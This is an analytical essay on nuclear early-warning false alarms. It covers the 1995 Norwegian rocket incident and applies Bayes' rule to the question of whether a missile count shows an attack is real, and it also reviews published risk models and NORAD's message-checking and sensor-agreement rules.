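A Norwegian and American team launched the rocket from the island of Andøya at 7:24 a.m. local time. It was a sounding rocket, which carries instruments through the upper atmosphere and falls back without entering orbit. According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, the scientists wanted to know what drives a fountain of charged particles that rises thousands of miles into space on the day side of the Earth. The rocket flew over the Svalbard archipelago and came down on the polar ice cap.

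The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII, a type much larger than those Russian operators were used to seeing from Andøya. Its first stage came from a retired American tactical missile, according to Chatham House. *The history of Andøya Rocket Range* (Thrane, 2018) calls the rocket the largest sounding rocket ever launched from the European mainland and gives its greatest height as 1,364.5 kilometres; NASA gives nearly 1,500. At either height, it looked much more like a long-range missile than did Andøya's small weather rockets, which climbed only 100 to 110 kilometres.

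### A notice for ships

Norway had announced the launch five weeks earlier. On 21 December 1994, its Foreign Ministry addressed a notice to the heads of foreign missions in Oslo, asking them to inform their national authorities and adding that no reply was necessary. Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) has published the full text.

The notice covered three launches, which could take place between 5 a.m. and noon on any of the 27 days from 15 January to 10 February, so a radar operator would not have known from it when to expect the rocket. The scientists could not be more precise because they were waiting for the right kind of aurora. Their conditions, which Deehr lists in *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations*, included green arcs against a red background and pulsations in the Earth's magnetic field.

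The ministry wrote the warning mainly for ships and listed the areas where each stage would fall. It did not give the rocket's height or mention that the rocket was larger than earlier ones, although a specialist might have guessed this from the words "four stage configuration". All the impact areas lay at or north of the launch site, and the last was a large ellipse centred less than five degrees from the North Pole. A radar operator who had this list could have compared it with the track on the screen.

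Accounts differ on why the notice did not help. Chatham House cites a claim that the Russian Foreign Ministry failed to pass it to the General Staff, and another, by US senator Pat Roberts, that it got lost in the mail. In 2005 the Russian Nuclear Forces Project suggested that Russian officials might have registered the letter without noticing that this rocket would be bigger. More than 600 launches had already taken place at Andøya, so the officials could have assumed this was another routine launch. By 2025 Podvig thought the notice had most likely never reached the radar operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command centre either.

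No treaty provided a more reliable way to give notice of the launch. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but Chatham House explains that the agreement did not cover a scientific rocket. Norway changed its notification procedures after the alarm. The United States and Russia later planned a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but American defence officials admitted to Forden that, had it existed in 1995, it could only have helped pass on the launch notice. Forden doubted that Russia would trust such a centre during a real American attack. The same doubt applies to any launch notice, since a country planning a surprise attack could send a false one.

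### What the radar operators saw

Most accounts say that the Olenegorsk radar, on the Kola Peninsula in Russia's far north-west, detected the rocket. In 2014, however, the Russian army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda credited the radar at Pechora, much further east. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes the article, an admiring profile of the Pechora station. Podvig names Olenegorsk because the rocket's path crossed that radar's field of view. The rocket flew high enough to be above the horizon over a very wide area, so Pechora may have tracked it too, but Olenegorsk was much closer and is the more likely source of the first report.

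Chatham House says the rocket's radar signature was similar to that of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*, the rocket also separated into several sections during the flight, as a Trident does when it releases its warheads. The rocket's sections were burned-out stages dropping away from the instruments. Radar shows that an object has divided, but during the first minutes it may not show whether the pieces are empty rocket motors or weapons.

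The launch area added to the suspicion. In the Frontline interview *bruce blair*, Blair said the Russian military took any unidentified launch from the Norwegian or Barents Sea seriously because Trident submarines sometimes patrolled there.

In a slightly different account quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the Russian warning system, said that the duty officer reported a ballistic missile "which started from the Norwegian territory". If the officer was confident that the missile came from land, he had some reason to doubt that it was a Trident. But Andøya is on the coast, and a radar that picks up a rocket already in flight can only estimate where it started. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, writes that the radar detected a launch from the Norwegian Sea.

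Sokolov added that on a different trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. The range is plausible, because a rocket that can climb about 1,400 kilometres almost straight up can travel at least twice that far when aimed for distance. But Moscow is less than 2,000 kilometres from Andøya, so the rocket would have had more than enough range to reach it. In Sokolov's view, a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight.

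### Why one missile was not reassuring

A single missile could have temporarily stopped Russian radars from detecting a larger attack that followed. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth fills the surrounding air with charged particles, which absorb and bend radar waves. Krasnaya Zvezda described such an explosion as a possible opening to a massive American attack, and said the Norwegian rocket's path resembled that of a Trident launched for this purpose. Forden and Wright give much the same account.

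In this scenario the first missile does not need to destroy any Russian weapons. The attacker would send the large force later, so Petrov's argument does not apply. An officer who expected a real attack to begin this way would find a warning of a single missile believable.

It is less certain that the officers on duty had this attack in mind. The Russian descriptions of it that Russia Matters quotes date from 2014 to 2018, and two are worded almost identically, so they probably share a source. Mikhail Rodkin wrote in the newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta in 2018 that the Russian military was studying this kind of attack at the time of the alarm. That makes the fear plausible, but it does not show that anyone raised it then. Chatham House mentions another possible fear, an attack on the nuclear submarines based on the Kola Peninsula. An American submarine had collided with a Russian missile submarine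 in the Arctic less than two years before.

### The path towards Spitsbergen

The most direct evidence of how the alarm ended comes from officers at the early-warning station, whom the Russian newspaper Izvestia quoted in August 1997. One said the trajectory "aimed toward Spitsbergen", the largest island of Svalbard, so no extraordinary action was needed. Izvestia reported that the officers had worked this out quickly.

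These officers stood to gain from a story in which they detected a serious threat and resolved it competently. Izvestia's sources said there was a proposal at the time to put missile defence under the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces. The alarm gave the early-warning officers a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were and delay the change. But the scientific records independently confirm the direction of the flight, so the officers' explanation at least fits what the radar should have shown.

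Smithsonian magazine reports that Russian procedure allowed only ten minutes to identify an attack, assess it and decide whether to retaliate, and that the rocket came down after 24 minutes. Deehr's countdown notes imply that it needed about 12 minutes to reach its highest point. The decision would therefore have been due while the rocket was still climbing, so officers had to rely on a prediction of where it would fall.

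The predicted impact point would have moved as the stages fired, and the impact areas in the Norwegian notice show roughly how far. The third stage was due to fall about 460 kilometres north of Andøya and the fourth about 1,800 kilometres north, so most of the distance came from the last motor. An operator who calculated the impact point before that motor fired would have got a point in the sea between Norway and Svalbard, and a minute or so later one near the Pole. Both points were well away from Russia, although a jump like that might look worrying.

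Once the motors had burned out, the rocket's path ruled out an attack on Moscow or the Kola bases. Rodkin wrote that it also ruled out an explosion meant to blind Russian radar, because the missile was not approaching Russian territory. This is less convincing, since an explosion can interfere with a radar without happening overhead. American ICBMs would approach over the Arctic, and the rocket was climbing into that part of the sky. The distance at which an explosion would do no harm depends on its size and height. Russia may have been fully reassured about this threat only when the rocket had passed its highest point without exploding.

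Political conditions also favoured a harmless explanation, although no officer quoted in these accounts gave them as a reason. Chatham House notes that the United States and Russia had agreed in January 1994 to stop aiming their missiles at each other. But according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, Yeltsin suggested the day after the launch that Norway and its Western partners might have been testing Russia's military readiness.

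### The missiles that did not follow

Forden's second reason for dismissing the alarm is that Russia still had enough early-warning satellites in 1995 to watch the American missile fields around the clock. He infers that Yeltsin's display "must have shown" that no massive attack was on its way. Chatham House identifies two working satellites, Cosmos 2217 and Cosmos 2261.

This judgement about attack size concerns the missiles that did not appear. A single missile could be the start of a large attack, but it could not disarm Russia if no others followed. Checking for more missiles is therefore a better way to use attack size as evidence than looking only at the first count.

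The timing makes Forden's inference stronger for land-based missiles. Russian radars would detect American ICBMs only late in their flight, so an explosion meant to blind the radars to them would have to come about 25 minutes after their launch. A submarine missile could reach the right height in much less time, so the ICBMs would have to launch before the submarine fired. Officers who saw a lone missile rising could have checked at once whether the satellites had already detected hundreds of launches.

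The satellites offered much less protection against a follow-up attack from submarines. Both satellites that Chatham House names were in the elongated orbits used by the first generation, and from those orbits they could not detect submarine launches. After the explosion, submarines in the same waters could have launched more Tridents while the radars were blind. The lack of satellite reports was therefore little evidence against such an attack, and officers had to depend on the rocket's path.

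No testimony confirms that anyone used the satellites in this way. Forden inferred from the condition of the satellite network what the displays should have shown. The lack of other launches probably reassured anyone who checked, but the only reason officers are known to have given for their decision, in Izvestia, is the rocket's path.

### Did Yeltsin open the briefcase?

The alarm became famous because of a statement Yeltsin made on 26 January. He said he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time the day before, immediately contacted the defence minister and his generals, and followed the rocket with them "from beginning to end". The briefcase, called Cheget, is a communications terminal that connects the president with the military leadership and lets them authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It cannot launch a missile by itself.

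Later writers disagree about how far the alarm went. Russia Matters has collected most of their views, and Podvig's 2005 account appears in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*.

| Account | How far the alarm went | How serious it was |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai Sokov, former Russian diplomat, 1997 | Automatically up to Yeltsin's briefcase, but reportedly not to launch crews at missile bases | Resolved in minutes |
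| David Hoffman, 1998 | To all three briefcases, with a higher alert throughout the strategic forces | Possibly among the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age |
| Peter Pry, former CIA official, 1999 | Yeltsin opened the briefcase believing the threat was real | "The single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" |
| Podvig, 2005 | Apparently all the way up the chain of command | Seriously exaggerated |
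| Podvig, 2020 | Probably to the command centre of the early-warning army, and very unlikely to Yeltsin | 3 out of 10 |

Podvig now doubts that anyone activated the briefcases on 25 January. In his 2025 paper he writes that no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it, and that some evidence suggests officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the following day. He cites a 2014 message from Blair for this, which is thin support for such a specific claim. Yeltsin's words fit a demonstration fairly well, because a recording could have shown him the whole flight, while anyone who joined a call after the radar raised the alarm would have missed the beginning. But he may just have been speaking loosely.

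Yeltsin had reasons to make the event sound dramatic. He gave his statement on the day he visited the industrial city of Lipetsk. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Visit Met With Bile, Gloom* describes both him and his military offensive in Chechnya as very unpopular there. The next day Veronika Kutsilo wrote in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the war had damaged Russia's image as a military superpower, and that the rocket had been useful because it let Yeltsin remind the world of his "half-forgotten" briefcase.

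The first news from Moscow had been unreliable too. On the day of the launch, the news agency Interfax quoted a Defence Ministry source as saying that Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

But Alexander Pikayev, who surveyed Russia's early-warning system in 1997, said in Frontline's *alexander pikayev* that the information had reached the national leadership and that Yeltsin had been able to use the briefcase. Sokov's account does not require Yeltsin to have done anything, because the system could have signaled the briefcase automatically before anyone assessed the alarm. An automatic signal on the 25th and a demonstration on the 26th could both have happened. Podvig rejects the idea that even an automatic signal was sent, and the Russian government has never published the details.

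The more dramatic versions go beyond this evidence. Smithsonian magazine reports that submarine commanders received orders to prepare for a nuclear response, which is hard to reconcile with Sokov's report that the alert did not reach launch crews at missile bases. Joseph Cirincione wrote in 2013 that "we believe" senior officers advised Yeltsin that he had to launch, but no Russian account quoted by Russia Matters describes such advice. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) printed a minute-by-minute "timeline for a catastrophe" in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, but they labelled it an extrapolation from the real events, so it is not a record of what officials did each minute.

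Pry's description assumes that Yeltsin opened the briefcase during the alarm, which is doubtful, and that an immediate launch was a real possibility. Podvig disputes the second assumption, arguing, as he does about 1983, that the leaders could at most have issued a preliminary command. No account suggests that they did. He also told Russia Matters that the Russian system is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile. The radar operators could not tell from the count of one missile whether the attack was real, but if Podvig is right, the low count made their superiors less likely to retaliate before finding out.

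## How much a missile count says about whether an attack is real

Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, while Russian planners could imagine an attack that began with a single missile. To choose between these views, an officer needs to estimate how often real attacks would be small and how often false alarms are small, though the second is easier to overlook.

### The argument and Bayes' rule

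The argument from size has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A real attack would be large.
2. The attack on the display is small.
3. The attack on the display is therefore probably false.

If every real attack were large, a small missile count would prove that the alarm was false. Nobody can claim that every real attack would be large, so the argument also depends on how often false alarms are small, which its premises leave out. A small count is evidence of a false alarm only if it is more common in false alarms than in real attacks. If one in ten of each were small, an officer would learn nothing from a small count, even though nine in ten real attacks would be large.

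The second premise depends on when the officer checks the count. A large attack can also begin with a low count, so five missiles are much better evidence of a false alarm if the count is still five several minutes later.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines these points:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of one in five. The prior odds are the odds that an alarm is real before considering the missile count, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that count in a real attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a false alarm. The count makes an attack more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

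### An example with illustrative figures

No country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so nobody can measure what share of real attacks would be small. The percentages in this example are illustrative.

Let the prior odds of a real attack be 1 to 1,000 in a calm period. The American record gives some support for odds of about this size. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives yearly totals that add up to 999 conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983, none of which involved a real attack. For this record, Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives a chance of 1 in 1,001, or odds of 1 to 1,000. Under the rule, every possible probability starts out equally likely, so the result is probably too high.

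Suppose the prior odds of a real attack during a crisis are 1 to 10. Soviet leaders "put little stock" in an attack without warning, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), but they were prepared to strike first if they thought an American attack was imminent. An alarm during a crisis is therefore more likely to be real than one at another time.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds in calm | Odds in a crisis |
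|---|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer missiles, if 1% of real attacks are that small | 1% ÷ 90% = 1/90 | 1 to 90,000 | 1 to 900 |
| Five or fewer missiles, if 30% of real attacks are that small | 30% ÷ 90% = 1/3 | 1 to 3,000 | 1 to 30 |
| 200 or more missiles | 90% ÷ 5% = 18 | 18 to 1,000, or about 2% | 18 to 10, or about 64% |
| 200 or more missiles, but silent sensors | 18 × (0.1% ÷ 99%) = 1/55 | 1 to 55,000 | 1 to 550, or about 0.2% |

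The calculation for a small count assumes that 90 percent of false alarms show five or fewer missiles. Such a count lowers the odds of a real attack by a factor of 90 if only 1 percent of real attacks would be that small, but by a factor of only 3 if 30 percent would be. In calm periods the difference hardly matters, because an attack is very unlikely either way. In a crisis, the first assumption gives odds of 1 to 900, while the second gives odds of 1 to 30, or about a 3 percent chance of a nuclear attack, which few people would ignore.

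Petrov later said that he put the chances at 50-50. If he had given the small count a likelihood ratio of 1/90, he must have thought, before considering the count, that a real attack was ninety times more likely than a false alarm, which does not fit his distrust of the satellites. Either he gave the count much less weight than popular accounts suggest, or "50-50" described a feeling rather than a calculation.

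Suppose that 200 or more missiles would appear in 90 percent of real attacks and 5 percent of false alarms. The probability that such a count reflects a real attack is then about 2 percent in calm periods and 64 percent in a crisis. The 90 percent figure is possible only if small attacks are rare. If 30 percent of attacks showed five missiles or fewer, at most 70 percent could show 200 or more, and the probability of a real attack in a crisis would be no higher than 58 percent.

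The 5 percent figure for false alarms is harder to defend. Hart and Goldwater listed four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980, and two of them followed displays of 200 missiles or more. If half of all serious false alarms look large, the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 1.8 and the probability of attack in a crisis falls from 64 to 15 percent. Four conferences are too few to establish the true share, but large false alarms need not be rare. Although falling debris usually looks like one missile, a simulation or a stray digit can show hundreds as easily as two.

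*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes a general problem with applying Bayes' rule to missile warning. Analysts may have so little evidence for the probabilities that their estimates are "fuzzy", and it is unclear how much weight a prudent decision-maker should give that uncertainty.

People can also misjudge how rare a convincing false alarm is. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, only partly accepts some analysts' argument that leaders would not believe a warning in peacetime, because a report of a large-scale attack might be alarming enough to change how leaders saw the political situation. An officer who thought only one false alarm in a thousand could look like a massive attack would use a likelihood ratio of 900 and put the chance of a real attack at 47 percent, even in a calm period. Podvig sees this as a particular danger in the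 United States, where operators regard the warning system as highly reliable and might not question a believable false report.

If working satellites and radars detect nothing, that is much stronger evidence against an attack than a small missile count. Suppose they would detect nothing in 0.1 percent of large attacks and 99 percent of false alarms. Detecting nothing would then divide the odds of an attack by 990, lowering its probability in a crisis from 64 percent to about 0.2 percent. The factor of 990 is eleven times the factor for a small count, even assuming that small attacks are very rare.

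An officer can multiply likelihood ratios in this way only if the two pieces of evidence do not share a source of error. According to notes on a 1987 study of command-system errors, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), several sensors are very unlikely to give a false warning at once unless they have a common way of failing. Podvig thought it "quite possible" that the United States would have launched in 1979 if the simulated attack had reached the satellite channel as well as the radar channel, even though the two channels would then have provided only one piece of evidence. He may be too pessimistic, since officers would still have had to convince the president within minutes.

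According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD worried that saboteurs or enemy jamming might be behind an unexplained failure that silenced a sensor, and it was prepared to treat such a failure as a sign of attack during a nuclear crisis.

### Real attacks that would be small

A real attack is most likely to be large if it is a first strike meant to disarm the other side. Podvig estimated in 2006 that an American strike on Russia would need 200 to 250 warheads for command centres, submarine ports and bomber bases alone. He assumed a similar number for a Russian strike on the United States, which also had 500 missiles in silos. With one warhead for each silo, Russia would need at least 700.

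The missile count could be much lower than that, because many missiles carry several warheads. Russia's SS-18 carried ten, so 70 of them could deliver 700 warheads. A serious attempt at a disarming strike could therefore appear on a display as far fewer than 200 missiles. But five SS-18s would deliver only 50 warheads.

A government with a different aim might fire only a few missiles, either to frighten an enemy into backing down or to destroy one base in a conventional war it was losing. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, notes that Washington and Moscow both reserve the option of using nuclear weapons first in a crisis or conventional conflict. Limited strikes are most likely in a crisis, when the prior odds of an attack are already higher. In the example, allowing for limited strikes and higher prior odds raises the odds of an attack after a count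 of five or fewer from 1:90,000 to 1:30, even though the display is the same.

An attack on leaders and communications might also need only a few missiles. During the Cold War the US Air Force was seriously worried about nuclear attacks on Washington, the telephone network, the power grid and command centres, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2024). Blair (2014) reports in *MAD Fiction* that Eric Schlosser obtained several declassified studies of such an attack, all of which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill or cut off the American leadership and destroy the means of sending launch orders. Blair adds that missiles from submarines off the coast could have reached Washington in six minutes, perhaps before anyone had told the president.

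Other analysts doubted that so small an attack would work. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies summarises one argument that enough of the American command system would survive to guarantee massive retaliation, partly because an enemy could not target command posts in the air. On this view, even an attempt to "stun" the system would have to be massive. A study that Podvig cites estimated that an attack on Russian command facilities would need about 175 warheads. But an attacker can kill a few leaders more easily than it can disable a whole network, and that might delay retaliation until a main attack arrived. A small missile count is therefore weaker evidence against an attack on command than against an attack on silos.

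If a country owns only a few missiles, the count is almost no evidence of whether an attack is real. Every attack it could make would involve five missiles or fewer, and 90 percent of false alarms in the example also show five or fewer, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Officers can adjust for this when they know where a missile came from, but this would be harder if it came from a submarine of unknown nationality.

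A missile crew or commander might also launch without authority, and such a launch could involve one missile or many. Under the American system that Blair describes, one two-person Minuteman crew's vote could launch a squadron of fifty missiles after at least half an hour, unless another surviving crew vetoed it. The missiles would be real even though no government had decided to start a war. A small count therefore makes a planned first strike less likely, but it does little to distinguish an unauthorised launch from a false alarm.

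Gennady Khromov told Podvig that the Soviet leadership might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because it would have assumed either was an accident. In that case, the small count would have been a reason for restraint even after the leaders knew the missile was real.

Finally, an enemy who knew that officers dismissed small attacks could deliberately open with one. The share of real attacks that are small therefore depends partly on how attackers expect the other side to judge them. But missiles held back to keep the count low destroy nothing in the first minutes, and the deception ends when the main force appears on the displays. An attacker would gain most if the opening missiles could kill leaders or blind sensors, as in the high-altitude strike that Russian writers connected with the 1995 rocket.

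A group trying to provoke a war would want to make a small attack, or no attack, look like a large one. Barrett and colleagues suggest that terrorists might try to imitate a first strike, for example by launching one country's missiles at another. An officer who treated a large count as proof of a real attack would be easier to deceive this way.

### Waiting costs less when the attack is small

There is a reply to these objections that does not require real attacks to be large. Leaders have to decide what to do as well as what to believe, and firing back at once makes sense only if:

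odds of a real attack > harm from firing at a false alarm ÷ harm from waiting during a real attack

Firing in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war, however many missiles the display showed. The harm from waiting depends on what the incoming missiles could destroy that an immediate launch would have saved. Five missiles could destroy only a small part of a large force, so waiting would do little harm, and an attack would have to be very likely to justify firing. A small apparent attack can therefore be a good reason to wait even when its size is poor evidence that the alarm is false.

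By Podvig's figures for 2005, the United States had about eight missile submarines at sea at any time, each carrying 24 missiles with about six warheads apiece. Together they carried about 1,150 warheads, which would have survived an attack on land targets.

Kimball also argues that neither the United States nor Russia needs to launch before the first explosions, because much of each country's forces could deliver a devastating response even after a massive strike. Phillips, in *No Launch on Warning*, likewise proposes waiting the few extra minutes until a detonation, which he says would eliminate the risk of starting a war because of a false warning. Under such a policy the missile count would matter much less, because leaders would wait whether the display showed five missiles or five hundred. They would still have to work out who was responsible for an explosion and whether it was deliberate.

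Blair argues that neither superpower could safely wait during the Cold War, because an attack could easily have destroyed its command system. If he is right, a few missiles aimed at Washington could make waiting more dangerous than many more aimed at silos. To reduce this danger, American presidents gave some generals conditional authority to launch, and the Soviet Union built reserve command posts that could order retaliation if the leadership was lost. These arrangements made it safer to wait, though delegating authority also gave more people the power to start a war. To judge the danger of waiting, leaders would need to know where the missiles were going as well as how many there were.

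The same comparison explains why officers could start bomber engines at odds that would never justify a launch. Starting the engines did little harm in a false alarm, so odds of 1 to 30 would be ample reason to do it.

### Published models of false-alarm risk

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) tried to calculate how often a false alarm might lead to war. They modelled a crisis in which the superpowers had adopted launch on warning. Both sides, they thought, would feel forced to do this because missiles with short flight times left almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack. Using NORAD's data, they found that about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

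A rough calculation shows how the risk can become so high. In the worst year from 1977 to 1983, American command posts held 255 conferences on possible threats, or about 21 every 30 days. If each alarm had a slightly more than 3 percent chance of being unresolved when leaders had to decide, the chance of at least one such alarm in a 30-day crisis would be about 50 percent. The result depends heavily on how long people take to resolve an alarm and on the assumption that leaders would fire if they ran out of time.

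Marsh, a naval officer, had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey on this point in her thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985). In that model, retaliation was automatic if an alarm lasted too long, and every conference on a possible threat counted as a false alarm. Marsh objected that this left out the people who made the decisions. She also thought that more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules for convening conferences might have increased their number without the system becoming less reliable. Using her own model, she found that accidental war was "not very probable" if the United States waited for two kinds of sensor to agree, but significantly more likely if it launched on warning.

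*The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (Blair, 1993) drew on discussions with American and Russian experts, including former Russian launch officers. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so one false report from a satellite or radar could be enough to produce that confidence.

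This method is wrong under Bayes' rule because intelligence about a crisis belongs in the prior odds. That intelligence was available before the alarm and would be the same whether the alarm was real or false, so it cannot confirm a particular satellite report as a radar can. In the example, a crisis and a large count from a single source give a 64 percent chance of attack, which leaves a 36 percent chance that the alarm is false.

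Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed of these models, using a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must combine to produce an accident. They calculated the yearly rate of mistaken launches by multiplying the rate of each kind of alarm by the chance that every later safeguard fails, then adding the results. They assumed the chance of an alarm still being unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time people take to resolve one. With an illustrative average of three minutes, about 3 percent of alarms would still be unresolved after a decision time of 11 minutes. The model's most likely decision time for a submarine attack is close to zero, so almost no alarms would be resolved in time.

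They made several other important assumptions:

- Russian warning systems and procedures work much like American ones.
- False alarms occur at random and at about the rate recorded from 1977 to 1983.
- The yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis is between 0 and 6 percent, with 2 percent most likely, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.
- Leaders need warnings from two kinds of sensor in calm, but one can be enough in a crisis.

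The model gave an average chance of mistaken nuclear war of 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent and a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm periods, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. Crises therefore accounted for about half the risk, despite taking up less than 1 percent of the time. Dividing the remaining 1 percent yearly risk by the average yearly chance of a crisis implies roughly one mistaken war for every two or three crises.

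This is close to Wallace and colleagues' result, but the two are not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their decision times from the earlier paper and their false-alarm rates from that paper and from Marsh. They added the chance of a crisis occurring and the possibility that leaders would decide not to launch.

The chance that a leader would launch missiles because of a false alarm is one of the weakest parts of the model. No leader has ever done so, so the model uses a formula that gives an average chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* cases without a launch. It counts only one case in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an average chance of one in three. Podvig has since argued that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin. If he is right and there were no such cases, the formula gives one in two, so evidence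 that the 1995 alarm was less serious would raise the estimated danger.

The model also describes a Threat Assessment Conference as following agreement between two kinds of sensor, but at least three of the four conferences in 1979 and 1980 do not fit that description. A single radar reported the missile off Oregon, and no sensor detected the attacks displayed in November 1979 and June 1980. By treating such alarms as corroborated, the model probably makes them look more convincing than they were. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, in which leaders would wait for explosions, is another reason to think the model's estimates are too high. The paper acknowledges that some of the inputs were probably overestimates, but warns that the model also leaves out many ways in which the system could fail.

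Other estimates are of a similar size. Barrett and colleagues compare their median with Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war from all causes, although they used his figures for the chance of a crisis. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013) uses Bayes' rule and other statistical methods to estimate a greater than 50 percent chance of nuclear war over 66 years, or slightly more than 1 percent a year. That figure also includes wars that grow out of a crisis or a conventional conflict. Hellman cautions in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that methods developed for nuclear power stations and spaceflight are difficult to apply to nuclear deterrence.

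The fault tree by Barrett and colleagues has no branch for the number of missiles reported. In their model, two alarms of the same type, with the same sensor evidence and political tension, have the same chance of leading to war whether the displays show one missile or 1,400. To include attack size, they would have needed to estimate how often real attacks and false alarms of each size occur, and how leaders would respond to them. The historical record contains some evidence about false alarms, but none about real attacks.

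## Writing the check as a fixed rule

Nobody on a conference call has time to estimate likelihood ratios, but someone can do that reasoning in advance and write down the result as a fixed rule. Under a threshold rule, for example, officers would treat a warning as real only if it showed 100 missiles or more. Under an agreement rule, they would do so only if a second kind of sensor also detected the attack.

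Some checks are easier than others to turn into rules. A computer needs no information about missiles to test whether a message arrived as it was sent. Someone must specify what each of two sources should detect, and when, before a rule can test whether they agree. Testing whether an attack makes strategic sense requires a view of what the enemy wants. After June 1980, NORAD automated much of its message checking, and SAC's officers received a written instruction to compare sources. None of the changes listed by Hart and Goldwater or the General Accounting Office tested whether an attack made strategic sense.

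### Catching a changed digit

NORAD added two error-detecting codes, a parity check and a cyclic redundancy check. With either code, the sender calculates a short check value from the message and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the values differ.

Parity is the simpler code. Digits are commonly written in binary with 0 as 0000 and 2 as 0010. The sender adds a fifth bit to make the total number of 1s even, so a zero is sent as 00000. If a faulty chip then turns the digit into a 2, the receiver gets 00100 and rejects it because it has an odd number of 1s. But 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001, each with two 1s, so a zero that became a 6 or a 9 would pass. If NORAD's messages encoded digits this way, with a parity bit for each, parity would have caught every stray 2 in 1980 but missed the 6 missiles shown at the Pentagon and the 9,000 at Fort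 Ritchie.

A cyclic redundancy check treats the message as one number, divides it by an agreed number and sends the remainder with the message. In a simplified version that divides by 7, a count of 0 is sent with a remainder of 0. If a fault then changed the count to 200, 6 or 9,000, the receiver would calculate a remainder of 4, 6 or 5 and reject the message. A false count of 2,002 would pass, because 7 divides it exactly. Real systems use binary arithmetic and much larger divisors. With a 16-bit remainder, a common length, only about one random change in 65,000 goes unnoticed.

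These codes work only if the sender calculates the check value before the error occurs. In 1980 the chip altered messages after NORAD's main computer had finished with them, and a check value calculated after the alteration would have matched the false count. Hart and Goldwater describe the new codes as "end-to-end", meaning they cover the whole route to the receiver. NORAD also added programs that traced each message through its preparation and confirmed that the output matched the input.

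The codes can detect a change without anyone having to predict which digits will change. This gives them an advantage over the software NORAD installed after 3 June, which was supposed to recognise a repeat of that particular error and failed three days later. The codes offer little protection against sabotage, however, because anyone who can alter a message and knows the method can calculate a matching check value.

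### Checking that reports agree

An intact message can still be false. No error-detecting code would have caught the simulated attack of November 1979, because NORAD's computers sent out exactly what the test had generated.

NORAD also stopped testing its lines with attack messages full of zeros. According to the General Accounting Office, it switched to standard communications test messages, which contained no missile count for a fault to alter. Any message in the attack format was then unusual, so NORAD could put monitors on the most important lines to sound an alarm whenever one went out. The National Security Archive explains that the alarm prompted a check of how much confidence the warning deserved. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts, and NORAD's commander now released every outgoing warning. This put a person between the computers and the rest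 of the command system, but added some delay.

SAC's old instruction required its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so it was in effect a threshold rule with the threshold set at one missile. The new instruction in *3/6 June False Indications* was an agreement rule, which required waiting for medium or high confidence from NORAD or for direct sensor data. Neither condition was met on 3 or 6 June, so under this rule the bomber crews would have stayed in their barracks both times, regardless of how many missiles the display showed.

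A temporary repair weakened some of the other checks. After 6 June, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Brown told Carter in a Department of Defense memo that all the command posts would then receive the same information, but that NORAD would lose some of the displays it used for detailed attack assessment. Identical displays are less confusing, but conflicting displays had helped officers recognise the false counts, and an error in the backup computer could have looked the same at every command post.

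### Two rules applied to the four alarms

The historical alarms provide a rough test of both rules.

| Case | Real only if the display shows 100 or more missiles | Real only if a second kind of sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Real | False: working satellites and radars detected nothing |
| June 1980 | Changes with the minute and the command post | False: no sensor detected anything |
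| September 1983 | False | No answer until missiles should be in radar view, then false |
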